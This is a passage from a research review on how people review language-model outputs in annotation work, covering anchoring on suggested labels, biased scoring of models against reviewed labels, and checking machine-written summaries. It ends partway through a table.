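Li and colleagues credit the good clustering scores to human supervision combined with active learning. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because BASS differs from the other tools in several ways. Only BASS trains a classifier on labelled documents and chooses which ones to label.

A user who labelled 50 bills and approved 93% of the suggestions would have changed only three or four. A version of BASS that always accepted a suggestion might therefore have scored nearly as well. Users may have contributed more than those few changes, by picking the best of three candidates and reusing the same name for similar bills. Consistent names matter a great deal for ARI, because a classifier that learns two names for one topic will split it. On the stories, users would have changed about 19 of 50 suggestions, so their judgement could have made more difference,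 but ARI was no better than with LDA.

Two more groups would have helped settle the matter, one using BASS with the model's suggestions accepted automatically and one in which people labeled 50 random documents instead of those the classifier chose. Li and colleagues ran a similar classifier without people, using the reference labels in place of a user's answers, but only to decide which topic model to build on.

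The preference results have a similar weakness. BASS users read dozens of summaries while building their topics, whereas the other participants received a finished list. That reading may have improved their answers as much as having better topics did. That benefit would be a good reason to take part in the labelling for someone who needs to understand a collection, but not for someone who only wants an accurate grouping.

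Users complained about the effort and did not know when to stop, because the tool did not show whether the list was complete. Li and colleagues conclude that people could skip most of this work on simple collections such as the bills. They estimate that BASS costs about $30 for 10,000 documents, including an hour of the user's time, compared with $65 for TopicGPT and $40 for LLooM. That advantage has probably disappeared, since Löwe and Silcock's agents sorted far more texts for less money in 2026.

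### Confidence in edited topics

People can be satisfied with a list of topics that their edits have not improved. In the 2020 study *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues gave 100 online workers ten LDA topics from 9,178 tweets complaining about airlines. The workers could edit the topics in nine ways, such as adding words, merging two topics or creating a new one, and the software recalculated the whole model after each edit. The 95 workers in the analysis made an average of 31 changes each. Of these, 98% thought they had improved the topics, but only 42% had improved them as measured by an automatic coherence score, which is based on how often a topic's top words occur together in Wikipedia. Their average trust in the tool was 5.3 out of 7, and they undid only about 2% of their changes.

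Smith-Renner and colleagues doubt that the score captures everything their participants cared about. It considers only the top words and gives all topics equal weight, and many words in the tweets do not occur in Wikipedia. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber also report that such scores agree poorly with human judgement, so the 42% does not prove that most people made the topics worse.

Lee and colleagues found no such conflict when 90 online workers each edited three topics. The workers rated the topic words clearer after editing (4.4 out of 5, up from 3.6), and the coherence score also rose. But in that experiment, an edit changed only what was on the screen. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, recalculation also affected topics the person had not touched, and in two of the three versions of the software, each update replaced about 12% of those topics' top words. People may therefore judge their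 own edit correctly but miss its side effects. This is consistent with *User Ex Machina* (2021), which simulated common user actions and found that they often lowered the quality of the topic model in ways that users would find difficult to judge. It recommends that tools show users how sensitive the model is to their changes.

The same problem can arise when a language model assigns texts to a written list of topics. If a reviewer broadens one topic's definition, the model may move texts into it from several other topics the next time it assigns them. A tool could show how many texts each edit moved, with a few examples.

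People also tolerated topics they had rated poorly. Two of the 20 topics in Lee and colleagues' interviews consisted of general words such as "people", "time" and "make". The participants gave both low ratings, but only two of the ten wanted to remove them. Three people thought that a topic about art concerned a "Mr. Jan" because "mr" and "jan" were next to each other in the word list, but "jan" was short for January. Names written by a language model avoid this kind of misreading, but a fluent name can make a mixed group of texts look coherent.

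### Testing whether a name is any good

The simplest way to check a name is to show it next to a text and ask whether it fits. Islam did this with the posts about veganism. After the refinement, GPT-4o assigned each post one of 14 topic names on X or one of 22 on Bluesky. Two experts judged 500 random posts from each platform and accepted the assigned name for 78.4% of those on X and 89.8% of those on Bluesky. Their judgements agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82. In the same test, they accepted only 30.4% of LDA's assignments on X, which shows that they did not accept everything.

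A vague name can still do very well in such a test. Islam had collected the posts by searching for words such as "vegan", so the name "posts about veganism" would fit nearly all 1,000 of them, but a reader would learn nothing from it. One of the actual names on X, "veganism impacts, challenges, and discussions", is almost as vague, and in Islam's error analysis it overlapped with the themes of advocacy, lifestyle and ethics. Similarly, TopicGPT's subtopic "Non-Human Intelligence" would fit all of Li and colleagues' stories, because they had instructed the model to write only about first contact with a non-human intelligence.

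Reviewers also see the machine's answer in the question, so anchoring can raise the acceptance rate, and they are not asked whether another name on the list would fit better. The high kappa does not remove either problem, because it shows only that the two experts accepted the same names. They might have chosen different ones if they had started with only the posts.

An intruder test avoids some of this. The reviewer sees, for example, five texts from one topic and one from elsewhere in the collection, and has to find the one that doesn't belong. Guessing gives the right answer 17% of the time. Reviewers would do little better than guessing on a topic as broad as "posts about veganism", because the intruder is about veganism too. The test checks the grouping, and it can also check the name if the reviewer sees only the topic's name alongside the texts and has to pick the text it doesn't describe.

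In Hoyle and Boyd-Graber's partly blind test, each person reads seven texts and 15 keywords from a topic and names it. They then rate from 1 to 5 how well seven more texts fit that name. These texts range from strong to weak members of the topic, and one has almost no connection with it, much like an intruder. If the topic is clear, people who haven't seen the names others chose should give similar ratings, and the ratings should follow the machine's ranking of the texts.

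Agreement between people varied widely. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for rating scales. For eight topics from each of three topic models, alpha averaged 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and only 0.31 to 0.37 on bills from the US Congress. It was 0.80 for groups built from Wikipedia's reference labels, so people can do the task well when the groups are clear. There was no such comparison for the bills, and agreement may have been low there because online workers found legislation hard to read.

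For one topic in the bills, people and GPT-4o wrote names that included "Individual Protection Laws", "Labor and Employment Legislation" and "Proposed employee protections". A reviewer shown only one of these names would probably approve it, although the first could include consumer law and the other two could not. BASS users approved 93% of the suggestions on the same kind of bills. They were labelling single documents, which is easier than naming a whole topic, but the contrast suggests that reviewers can approve most suggestions and still disagree a good deal about what a topic covers.

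A definition with explicit limits makes such differences visible. The system in *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* writes four statements of what belongs in each topic and four of what does not. But the exclusions need to be things a reader might confuse with the topic. For "Advanced Prosthetic Devices", the system excluded textile manufacturing, food preservation, water purification and kitchen utensil design, which hardly anyone would have looked for there. Even so, a language model rated the exclusions in the system's definitions for government reports 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness.

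Blind naming takes longer than approving names because several people have to read at least 14 texts for each topic. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber found that the best language models could replace one of these people, with results statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator's. A project could therefore have a model run the test on every topic and ask people to name only the topics where the model's ratings disagree with the grouping. The model that wrote the original names is a poor choice for this because it may make the same mistakes again.

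## Reviewing suggested labels: what changes when the suggestion is visible

After a project has settled on a list of topics, a language model can suggest labels for each text, and a person can confirm or change them. Because of anchoring, people who see a suggestion usually end up closer to it than they would have alone. Automation bias concerns wrong suggestions, but anchoring can also help, since a reviewer may accept a good label they would have overlooked. Researchers can measure anchoring by having other people label texts without suggestions.

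### Online workers and 20 themes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this with 410 online workers. The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook (a list of labels to apply) with 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism", and an excerpt could have several themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

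One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text under the excerpt, as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or already highlighted in the answer form. Each person worked in only one condition. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose.

| People who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
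| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting did not protect the labels from the suggestion's influence, because all five people saw the same suggestion. Voting can even increase that influence. Suppose each person chooses a certain label with probability 0.44 without a suggestion and 0.70 after seeing it suggested. If they decide independently, the probability that at least three of five choose it rises from 39% to 84%, an increase of 45 percentage points, compared with 26 for each person.

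Without suggestions, the theme "Basing decisions on data" applied to four of the 200 conversation excerpts and was the least common of three personal reasons for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's labels shown as text, it applied to 19, as many as "Getting back to normal". A health department could reasonably plan a different campaign depending on which result it saw.

The workers seemed to be reading before they answered. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in test questions with fairly obvious answers, and people failed about 12% of them, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident about their answers. In a partial repeat with conversations from Boston and a codebook of 41 themes, people with suggestions again felt they understood the community better, and they rated the suggestions about as helpful as in the first study.

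None of this shows that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted workers were not experts, and in a trial run their agreement with each other was poor to moderate on most themes. GPT-4 may have recognised some themes that they missed.

### Four experts and 20 topics

Experts can be anchored too, although the evidence comes from very few people. In the second stage of their study, Choi and colleagues asked the four policy experts to apply their final list of 20 topics to four more interviews about AI policy in India, each about 44 paragraphs long. Every expert labelled one interview alone and a different one with GPT-4's labels visible, and each interview was labelled once in each way. The table gives each expert's agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) and reading speed in words per minute.

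| Expert | Kappa, alone | Kappa, with labels | Speed, alone | Speed, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 | 96 (experts 1–3) | 225 (experts 1–3) |

Choi and colleagues left the fourth expert out of the average speeds because of interruptions during the work. The other three experts' speeds rose by 18%, 133% and 280%, so the average gain of 133% is a poor guide to how much time another expert would save. Including the fourth expert would lower the average gain to 64%.

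The individual results don't strongly support Choi and colleagues' further claim that speed tended to rise with agreement. The third expert became almost four times as fast while agreeing with GPT-4 hardly more than before, and the fourth agreed much more but worked more slowly. Some of these differences may come from the interviews, since each expert read a different one in each condition.

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the rise in agreement. Their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent observations, but these come from only four experts, each with their own labelling habits. A paired t-test on the four pairs of kappas in the table gives a p-value of about 0.09. Agreement rose for all four experts, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

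### Misled or reminded?

Choi and colleagues argue that the suggestions caused the higher agreement, since nothing else differed between the two conditions, and their experiment supports this reasonably well. They conclude from this that the experts were biased, but the higher agreement doesn't show that the experts' judgement got worse. An expert who reads a long paragraph about data protection may forget to label a passing remark about universities. If GPT-4 suggests "academia" and the expert accepts it, both agreement and label quality rise.

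Based on the precision and recall figures, for every 100 labels that GPT-4 gave, experts working alone gave about 44 of the same ones and added about 31 of their own. Experts who saw the suggestions accepted about 71 and added about 19. The extra 27 accepted labels could all be useful reminders, but reminders don't explain why the experts added fewer labels of their own, which happened in all four interviews. They may have stopped looking once a paragraph had a plausible label, or a suggested label may have covered something they would otherwise have called by a different name.

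Whether anchoring helps depends on who is right when the person and the machine would have disagreed. Suppose visible suggestions make people switch to the machine's label on a share w of all texts. Accuracy then changes by

w(m − h)

where m is the share of those texts on which the machine is right, and h the share on which the person would have been right alone. The rise in agreement tells us about w, but only an independent reference can tell us about m and h. In the experiments that had some kind of independent judge, the difference between them was sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes close to zero.

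**A case where the machine was right more often**

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o and the judges agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences when the judges worked from scratch, and on 72% of 4,165 sentences when the judges could see GPT-4o's label. The two sets covered different topics, so some of the 16-point gap may reflect easier material.

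Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements afresh. Where the NIST judges had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31% of the time. The NIST judges had sometimes missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a visible label could have prompted them to look for these. If seeing the labels changed 16% of the judgements, and these were typical disagreements, accuracy would have risen by 0.16 × (0.51 − 0.31), or about three percentage points. That estimate relies on one person's opinion of who was right.

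**In one study, the person was right more often.** In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues studied grammar instead of topics. Five students with months of training marked each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words in 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The fifth compared the three versions without knowing where they came from.

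Where the versions differed, this judge preferred the one made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, so the parsers' errors had survived the correction. The comparison somewhat favours the version made from scratch, because two students worked on it and only one worked on each of the others. Berzak and colleagues note that an influential 1993 experiment on part-of-speech tags found the opposite. People who corrected a program's output worked much faster and produced better and more consistent tags.

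**Seeing the suggestions made little difference in one study.** In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, independently label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system, using a 72-item codebook. The average overlap between two sets of labels (shared labels as a fraction of all labels in either set) was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did poorly by the usual standard.

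An education researcher then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had made them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, which is no detectable difference. If people in this project had seen the models' labels and moved towards them, agreement would have risen a lot, but quality, by this researcher's judgment, would have stayed about the same.

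The formula ignores that reviewers don't switch labels at random. If they mostly switch when there is a good reason for the machine's label, m will be higher on the switched texts than on disagreements in general, which counts in the reviewers' favour. But fluent wrong suggestions can lower m on those texts.

### Students labelling tweets

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting the government's pandemic measures, opposing them, neutral, or unrelated. On 60 tweets that four researchers had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, while a group shown suggestions from a fixed model was right 91% of the time. Students in that group also agreed with each other more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 compared with 0.48.

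However, the 60 test tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, so its suggestions were 97% correct on them, compared with 68% on tweets held back from training. The students' final labels were still six points less accurate than the suggestions. The result shows that anchoring on very good suggestions helps, but not what happens when suggestions are about as accurate as the students themselves.

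Beck, Lee and colleagues also point out that the students accepted about the same share of suggestions in both rounds, 73% and then 72%, and conclude that the students remained critical. An acceptance rate alone can't show this. If 68% of the suggestions are correct and people accept 72% of all suggestions, the final labels could be anywhere from 40% correct, if people reject only correct suggestions, to 96% correct, if they reject only wrong ones and fix each one they reject.

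The students' most common correction, made 99 times, was from "comment" to "unrelated". One of these tweets was about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a journey, and the model had apparently mislabelled it because it contained the word "measures". People evidently catch mistakes that are obvious to anyone who reads the text. This fits the greenhouse gas experiment, where workers caught most misspelt numbers but few violations of a definition.

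### Ambiguous texts

Some texts have no single right label that a suggestion could move reviewers toward or away from. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two experts agreed on 93% of ordinary texts but on 60% of those where language models disagreed. Agreement between models and agreement between non-expert coders fell in a similar way, which suggests that the texts themselves were ambiguous.

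If five people see the same suggestion for such a text, they may all accept it, and the label will look certain. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form already highlighted them. Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of how reliable labels are, but when everyone starts from the same suggestion, it partly measures the suggestion's influence. Researchers who want to know how differently people read a text would lose that information.

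Visible suggestions influence reviewers more in some settings than in others. The organisers of TREC, the evaluation series behind Thakur and colleagues' study, also had people grade how relevant passages were to a search query, on a four-level scale. In two conditions of *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered irrelevant. People who graded the rest without seeing GPT-4o's grades called 28% irrelevant and put 37% in the top two levels. People who could see and edit the grades called 24% irrelevant and put 36% in the top two levels. The visible grades had little effect on the totals, though the topics again differed between conditions and individual grades may have moved in both directions.

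Experts may also be harder to sway than the online workers. Beck, Lee and colleagues cite several studies from before large language models in which suggestions did not measurably bias experts. Choi and colleagues' experts did move towards GPT-4's suggestions, but there were only four experts. Better models should make anchoring less harmful on average, because the model will be right more often when it and the reviewer disagree, though its remaining errors may be harder to notice. No one seems to have repeated Schroeder and colleagues' experiment using experts, a 2026 model and an independent reference yet.

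### Do suggestions save time?

The main reason to show suggestions is to save time, but the results for speed vary even more than those for quality. Schroeder and colleagues expected suggestions to make their workers faster, but the workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, but unless that took more than 12 seconds per excerpt, none of these groups saved time on the labelling itself. With suggestions from Llama 3.1, people took 91 seconds per excerpt.

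Two other studies found clear time savings. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked 24 yes-or-no labels for emotion and tone on 40 short Polish texts. The work took about 50% longer when they couldn't see the model's labels. In *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators analysed opinions in reviews by marking phrases and choosing a category and a sentiment for each. Suggestions reduced their time by 31%.

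| Experiment | Task | Time with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues, shown as text | 20 themes per excerpt | 44% more |
| Schroeder and colleagues, highlighted | 20 themes per excerpt | 22% more |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston | 41 themes per excerpt | 17% more |
| Hellwig and colleagues | Phrases, categories and sentiments | 31% less |
| Langner and colleagues | 24 yes-or-no labels per text | 33% less |
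| Choi and colleagues, three experts | 20 topics per paragraph | 57% less |

How much work it takes to enter an answer probably explains some of the variation. A suggestion can replace several clicks for each opinion in Hellwig and colleagues' tool, and 24 decisions in Langner and colleagues' study. In Schroeder and colleagues' text condition, people had to read the excerpt and the suggestions and still fill in the whole form. The highlighted labels removed part of that work, and people were faster with them than with text. Experience may matter too, since all the savings came from experts or regular annotators and the losses came from online workers.

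Faster work can also be careless. One of the German students spent less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. Beck, Lee and colleagues removed this student's labels, as most researchers would, but a company that pays per item may never notice such a reviewer.

Some tools use the reviewer's earlier labels to make new suggestions, so early mistakes could affect later ones. Hellwig and colleagues' tool gives the model the ten most similar texts that the annotator has already labelled, so a wrong label that the annotator accepts can reappear as an example for later suggestions. In the German study, one group received suggestions from a model that was retrained on each student's own labels after every ten tweets. The overall acceptance rate was about the same in both rounds (68% in the first and 69% in the second), but individual students' rates differed more in the second.

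### Ways to weaken the pull

The surest way to keep a suggestion from influencing a judgement is to show it afterwards. The language-learning company Duolingo did this for *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short texts in 11 languages with labels for what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. One trained person per language labelled every text before any model output was used. A senior expert then reviewed selected texts where the model's label differed, and kept the person's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

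Gao and colleagues report that models still helped to identify overlooked cases, though the texts were unusually difficult because the team had deliberately chosen many on which earlier labels and a model disagreed. Having people label items before they see the model's labels also limits the second check to items where the two disagree. In the TREC study, a person and a model matched on 56% of the items, so only 44% would need another look.

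Hiding the suggestions gives up any time they would have saved. Langner and colleagues found that agreement dropped only slightly when their annotators worked without seeing the suggested labels, so they went back to showing them. With two annotators and 40 texts, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. On a task like Schroeder and colleagues', hiding the suggestions would apparently have lost no time, since people were faster without them.

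*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents that shows the reviewer two conflicting model outputs, and argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the system's design, not on a comparison with reviewers who saw one output or none. If both outputs are wrong, the reviewer may still pick one of them instead of a better third label.

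The parser experiment gives some support for using two programs. When a student had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed, the blind judge preferred the version made from scratch in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had proposed the same analysis, the judge preferred the from-scratch version in only 52% to 58% of cases. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which programs agree and label the rest from scratch.

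Agreement between language models is less reassuring, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of unassisted people (0.44 and 0.47). The two models would therefore have agreed on some labels that people did not choose on their own.

Displaying suggestions less prominently seems to achieve little. People who saw GPT-4's labels as plain text had to enter every answer themselves, yet the majority still chose more than 80% of those labels. Telling people that the labels came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them. The strongest display, which highlighted the labels, had one clear effect, which was to make unanimous agreement more common.

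*Showing suggestions only on request* may lead reviewers to think about the text first. The experiments on topics and themes described above all showed suggestions automatically, so they don't test this. It may not help, because reviewers would probably ask for suggestions on difficult texts, where models are also least reliable. And the physicians in Pakistan who could consult a language model still did worse when its recommendations contained errors, despite their training.

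Some projects replace the human reviewer with a second language model, but an earlier label can sway models too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Duricic and Lacic (2026) gave models an earlier label along with the item to judge. In company data with reference labels from people, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into errors. Asking the models to reason step by step or to disregard the label did not reduce the overall effect. The obvious remedy is to hide the label, and a model reviewer costs no more to run without it.

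A project can also measure how much visible suggestions influence its own reviewers. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 texts and the tool hides the suggestion on a random 200. If they match the model on 60% of the hidden labels and 80% of the visible ones, the suggestions are changing about one label in five. Another person can then judge some of the disagreements from the hidden set without knowing which label came from the model. If that person mostly sides with the model, the suggestions probably help more than they harm, and the project can keep showing them.

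### Scoring the model that made the suggestions

Even when reviewed labels are better than blind ones, they should not serve as the reference for scoring the model that suggested them. If reviewers edit the model's labels and somebody then compares the two versions, the score is simply the share of labels that the reviewers left alone. With a, d and f as before (the machine's accuracy, the share of errors that reviewers notice and the share of right labels they spoil), this is

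a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)

When a model's accuracy is measured against the reviewed labels, every error the reviewers miss counts as correct. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the items, and the reviewers catch half of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct labels. The model will then appear to be 84% accurate. If the reviewers approved every label, it would appear to be 100% accurate.

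The score can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model is 90% accurate, and its reviewers notice 60% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct labels. It will score 92%. A model that is only 80% accurate will score 95% if its reviewers notice 20% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct labels.

In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For the theme "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, so it appeared to handle well a theme on which it had agreed little with unassisted people. Part of the increase may reflect labels that people had overlooked, but these can't be told apart from accepted errors using the scores alone.

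Testing against labels corrected from one model's output can also raise another model's score. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, two parsers each analysed about 82% of words correctly when measured against labels made from scratch. Each scored 88% to 89% against labels that students had corrected from its own output. Each also scored 84% to 85% against labels corrected from the other parser's output, because the two shared some errors that the students had left uncorrected. A company that compares several models on labels it has reviewed from one of them would therefore favour that model most, and probably favour models in general over people.

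When two people correct the same suggested labels, each person's labels can match the model's more closely than they match the other person's. Suppose each reviewer independently changes 10% of a set of yes-or-no labels. Each reviewer's labels then match the model's 90% of the time, but the two reviewers' labels match only 82% of the time. Langner and colleagues found a similar pattern among annotators who corrected visible labels. Agreement with the model was 0.82 for one annotator and 0.80 for the other, while agreement between the annotators was 0.79. Correcting the model's labels would be expected to produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that the model labels as well as a person.

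Such scores still appear in recent work. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, Llama 3.3 marked signs of cognitive bias in 400 examples. Two people judged whether its labels were right, and the researchers reversed any that a person had marked wrong. They then compared the model with these corrected labels and reported kappas of about 0.9. They had also used the same 400 examples to improve the model's instructions, which is another reason to expect a high score. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, two of the researchers confirmed or corrected labels from Claude models. Their reported kappa is an average that includes the agreement between the models and these corrected labels.

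To score a model fairly, a project needs some labels from people who have not seen the model's labels. Labeling 300 random texts this way is enough to estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within about five percentage points. The project can still use the reviewed labels for everything else. Blind-first review provides both kinds of label, as long as the tool stores the reviewer's first answer before showing the suggestion and keeps that answer even if the reviewer changes their mind.

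## Reviewing machine-written summaries

A summary of many texts can contain a false statement, omit something important, or give a point more or less weight than the texts do. How much a reviewer has to read depends on which of these faults they are looking for.

Suppose a model summarizes a cluster of 200 messages from bank customers and cites ten of them. If the summary includes the sentence "Some customers were charged twice for one withdrawal", the reviewer can open the cited message and check whether it supports this. But if ten customers complained about rude staff and the summary leaves this out, nothing on the screen points to their messages, as with a missing topic. Ten messages drawn at random would include none of these complaints 59% of the time. The cited messages are probably even less likely to include one, because the model chose them to support what it did write.

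| What the reviewer wants to find | Messages to read | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement with a citation | 10 | 5 minutes |
| One message on a missing theme that 5% mention (95% chance) | 51 | 26 minutes |
| Three such messages (95% chance) | 100 | 50 minutes |
| Every omission | 200 | 100 minutes |

To check a summary's emphasis, the reviewer has to count how many messages make each point. By reading 50 random messages, a reviewer can estimate the share of customers who complained about fees to within about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a summary that says "most customers" when the true share is 20%, but not to tell 45% from 55%.

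Omissions are common and take a lot of effort to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of notes by AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians also reported missing information in AI summaries more often than invented information. But a cluster summary has to leave most things out, so its reviewer must also judge which omissions matter.

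There is less evidence on whether summaries preserve the emphasis of the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that Llama models and GPT-3.5 changed the framing of product reviews and interviews, for example from positive to neutral, in about 15% of summaries. The small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), newer models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them were less well represented, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

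Two summaries of the same cluster can also differ in emphasis without either being clearly false. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, clustered physicians' complaints and summarised each cluster by hand and with GPT-4o. For 32 comments about the diagnosis and plan section of the note, the researchers' summary mentions missing information, while the model's mentions redundancy. The researchers had shortened the model's text, which may explain some of the difference. A reviewer would have to read the comments to know which problem was more common.

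### Critiques written by a model

In an early experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could point reviewers to faults they would otherwise miss. They trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a passage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique corrected the setting to a video game.

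Labellers looked for faults in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted. Labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Both groups took about the same time, apart from the time needed to write up the additional faults.

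The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers' criticisms. But assisted labellers made more criticisms, so by these figures the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone who rewrote a summary to satisfy every criticism would therefore make more unnecessary changes as well as more repairs.

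With the critiques, labellers also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, which seems promising for catching omissions. But almost any summary leaves something out, so a model can produce many valid critiques of this kind without being able to distinguish a complete summary from one that lacks an important fact.

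### Clinicians who edit drafts

Medicine has some of the best evidence on editing, because clinicians already use AI drafts. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or to write from scratch with the same templates. Seventeen physicians each completed a discharge summary and a shorter referral for six simulated patients. Specialists who did not know which method the physician had used rated the documents from 0 to 10.

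| Document | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft | Time saved by editing a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 59 seconds |
| Referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 | −53 seconds |

Editing improved the drafts a good deal, and the edited drafts scored higher than documents written from scratch. This fits the better results for creation tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. However, the advantage over writing from scratch was statistically significant only for referrals, and neither difference in time was significant. Only one specialist rated each case, and the hospital department had helped to develop the drafting tool. The model was small and is now old, so drafts from a current model would probably need less correction.

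*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the drafts did not consistently save time.

A higher rating does not show how many faults the physicians missed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But *One note in three* (2026), a companion study to Fox and colleagues' paper, cites an AI vendor's study in which clinicians working without aids found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The large gap suggests that unaided clinicians miss errors, though the vendor has an interest in this result and some of the additional findings may be false alarms.

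It is unclear whether clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements. *For the record* suggests that they may, since catching an omission requires recognising what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. That result may not carry over to a summary of 200 messages, because a single consultation is easier to reread or remember.

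Reviewers also mark correct statements as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people compared short summaries with longer descriptions and marked passages they considered unsupported, misleading or incorrect. Experts then examined 20 marked passages of each type and found no error in slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that people who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as wrong.

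### How to measure editing effort

Researchers usually measure editing by comparing the draft with the final text. The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. The *translation edit rate* (TER) counts edits to words and treats moving a block of words as one edit.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, proposed a measure that makes copying and moving text cheap:

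d(S → T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S)

S is the draft, T is the edited text, and S|T is the two joined together. LZ is the number of phrases into which the Lempel–Ziv 77 compression algorithm divides a text. The algorithm works from left to right, and each phrase is the longest stretch that has already occurred. An unchanged paragraph therefore adds about one phrase, while a newly written one adds many. Moving a 200-character sentence from the end of the draft to the beginning can add as much as 400 to the Levenshtein distance, but it adds only one or two phrases to the compression distance.

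To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 French accounting questions. Four accountants then corrected every answer using an expert's answer, and the software recorded how long each correction took. The table shows the correlation between each distance and editing time, first for the draft alone and then for the draft joined with the expert's answer. The last two columns use older data from five professional translators who corrected machine translations.

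| Measure | Accountants' time, draft only | Accountants' time, draft and expert answer | Translators' keystrokes | Translators' time |
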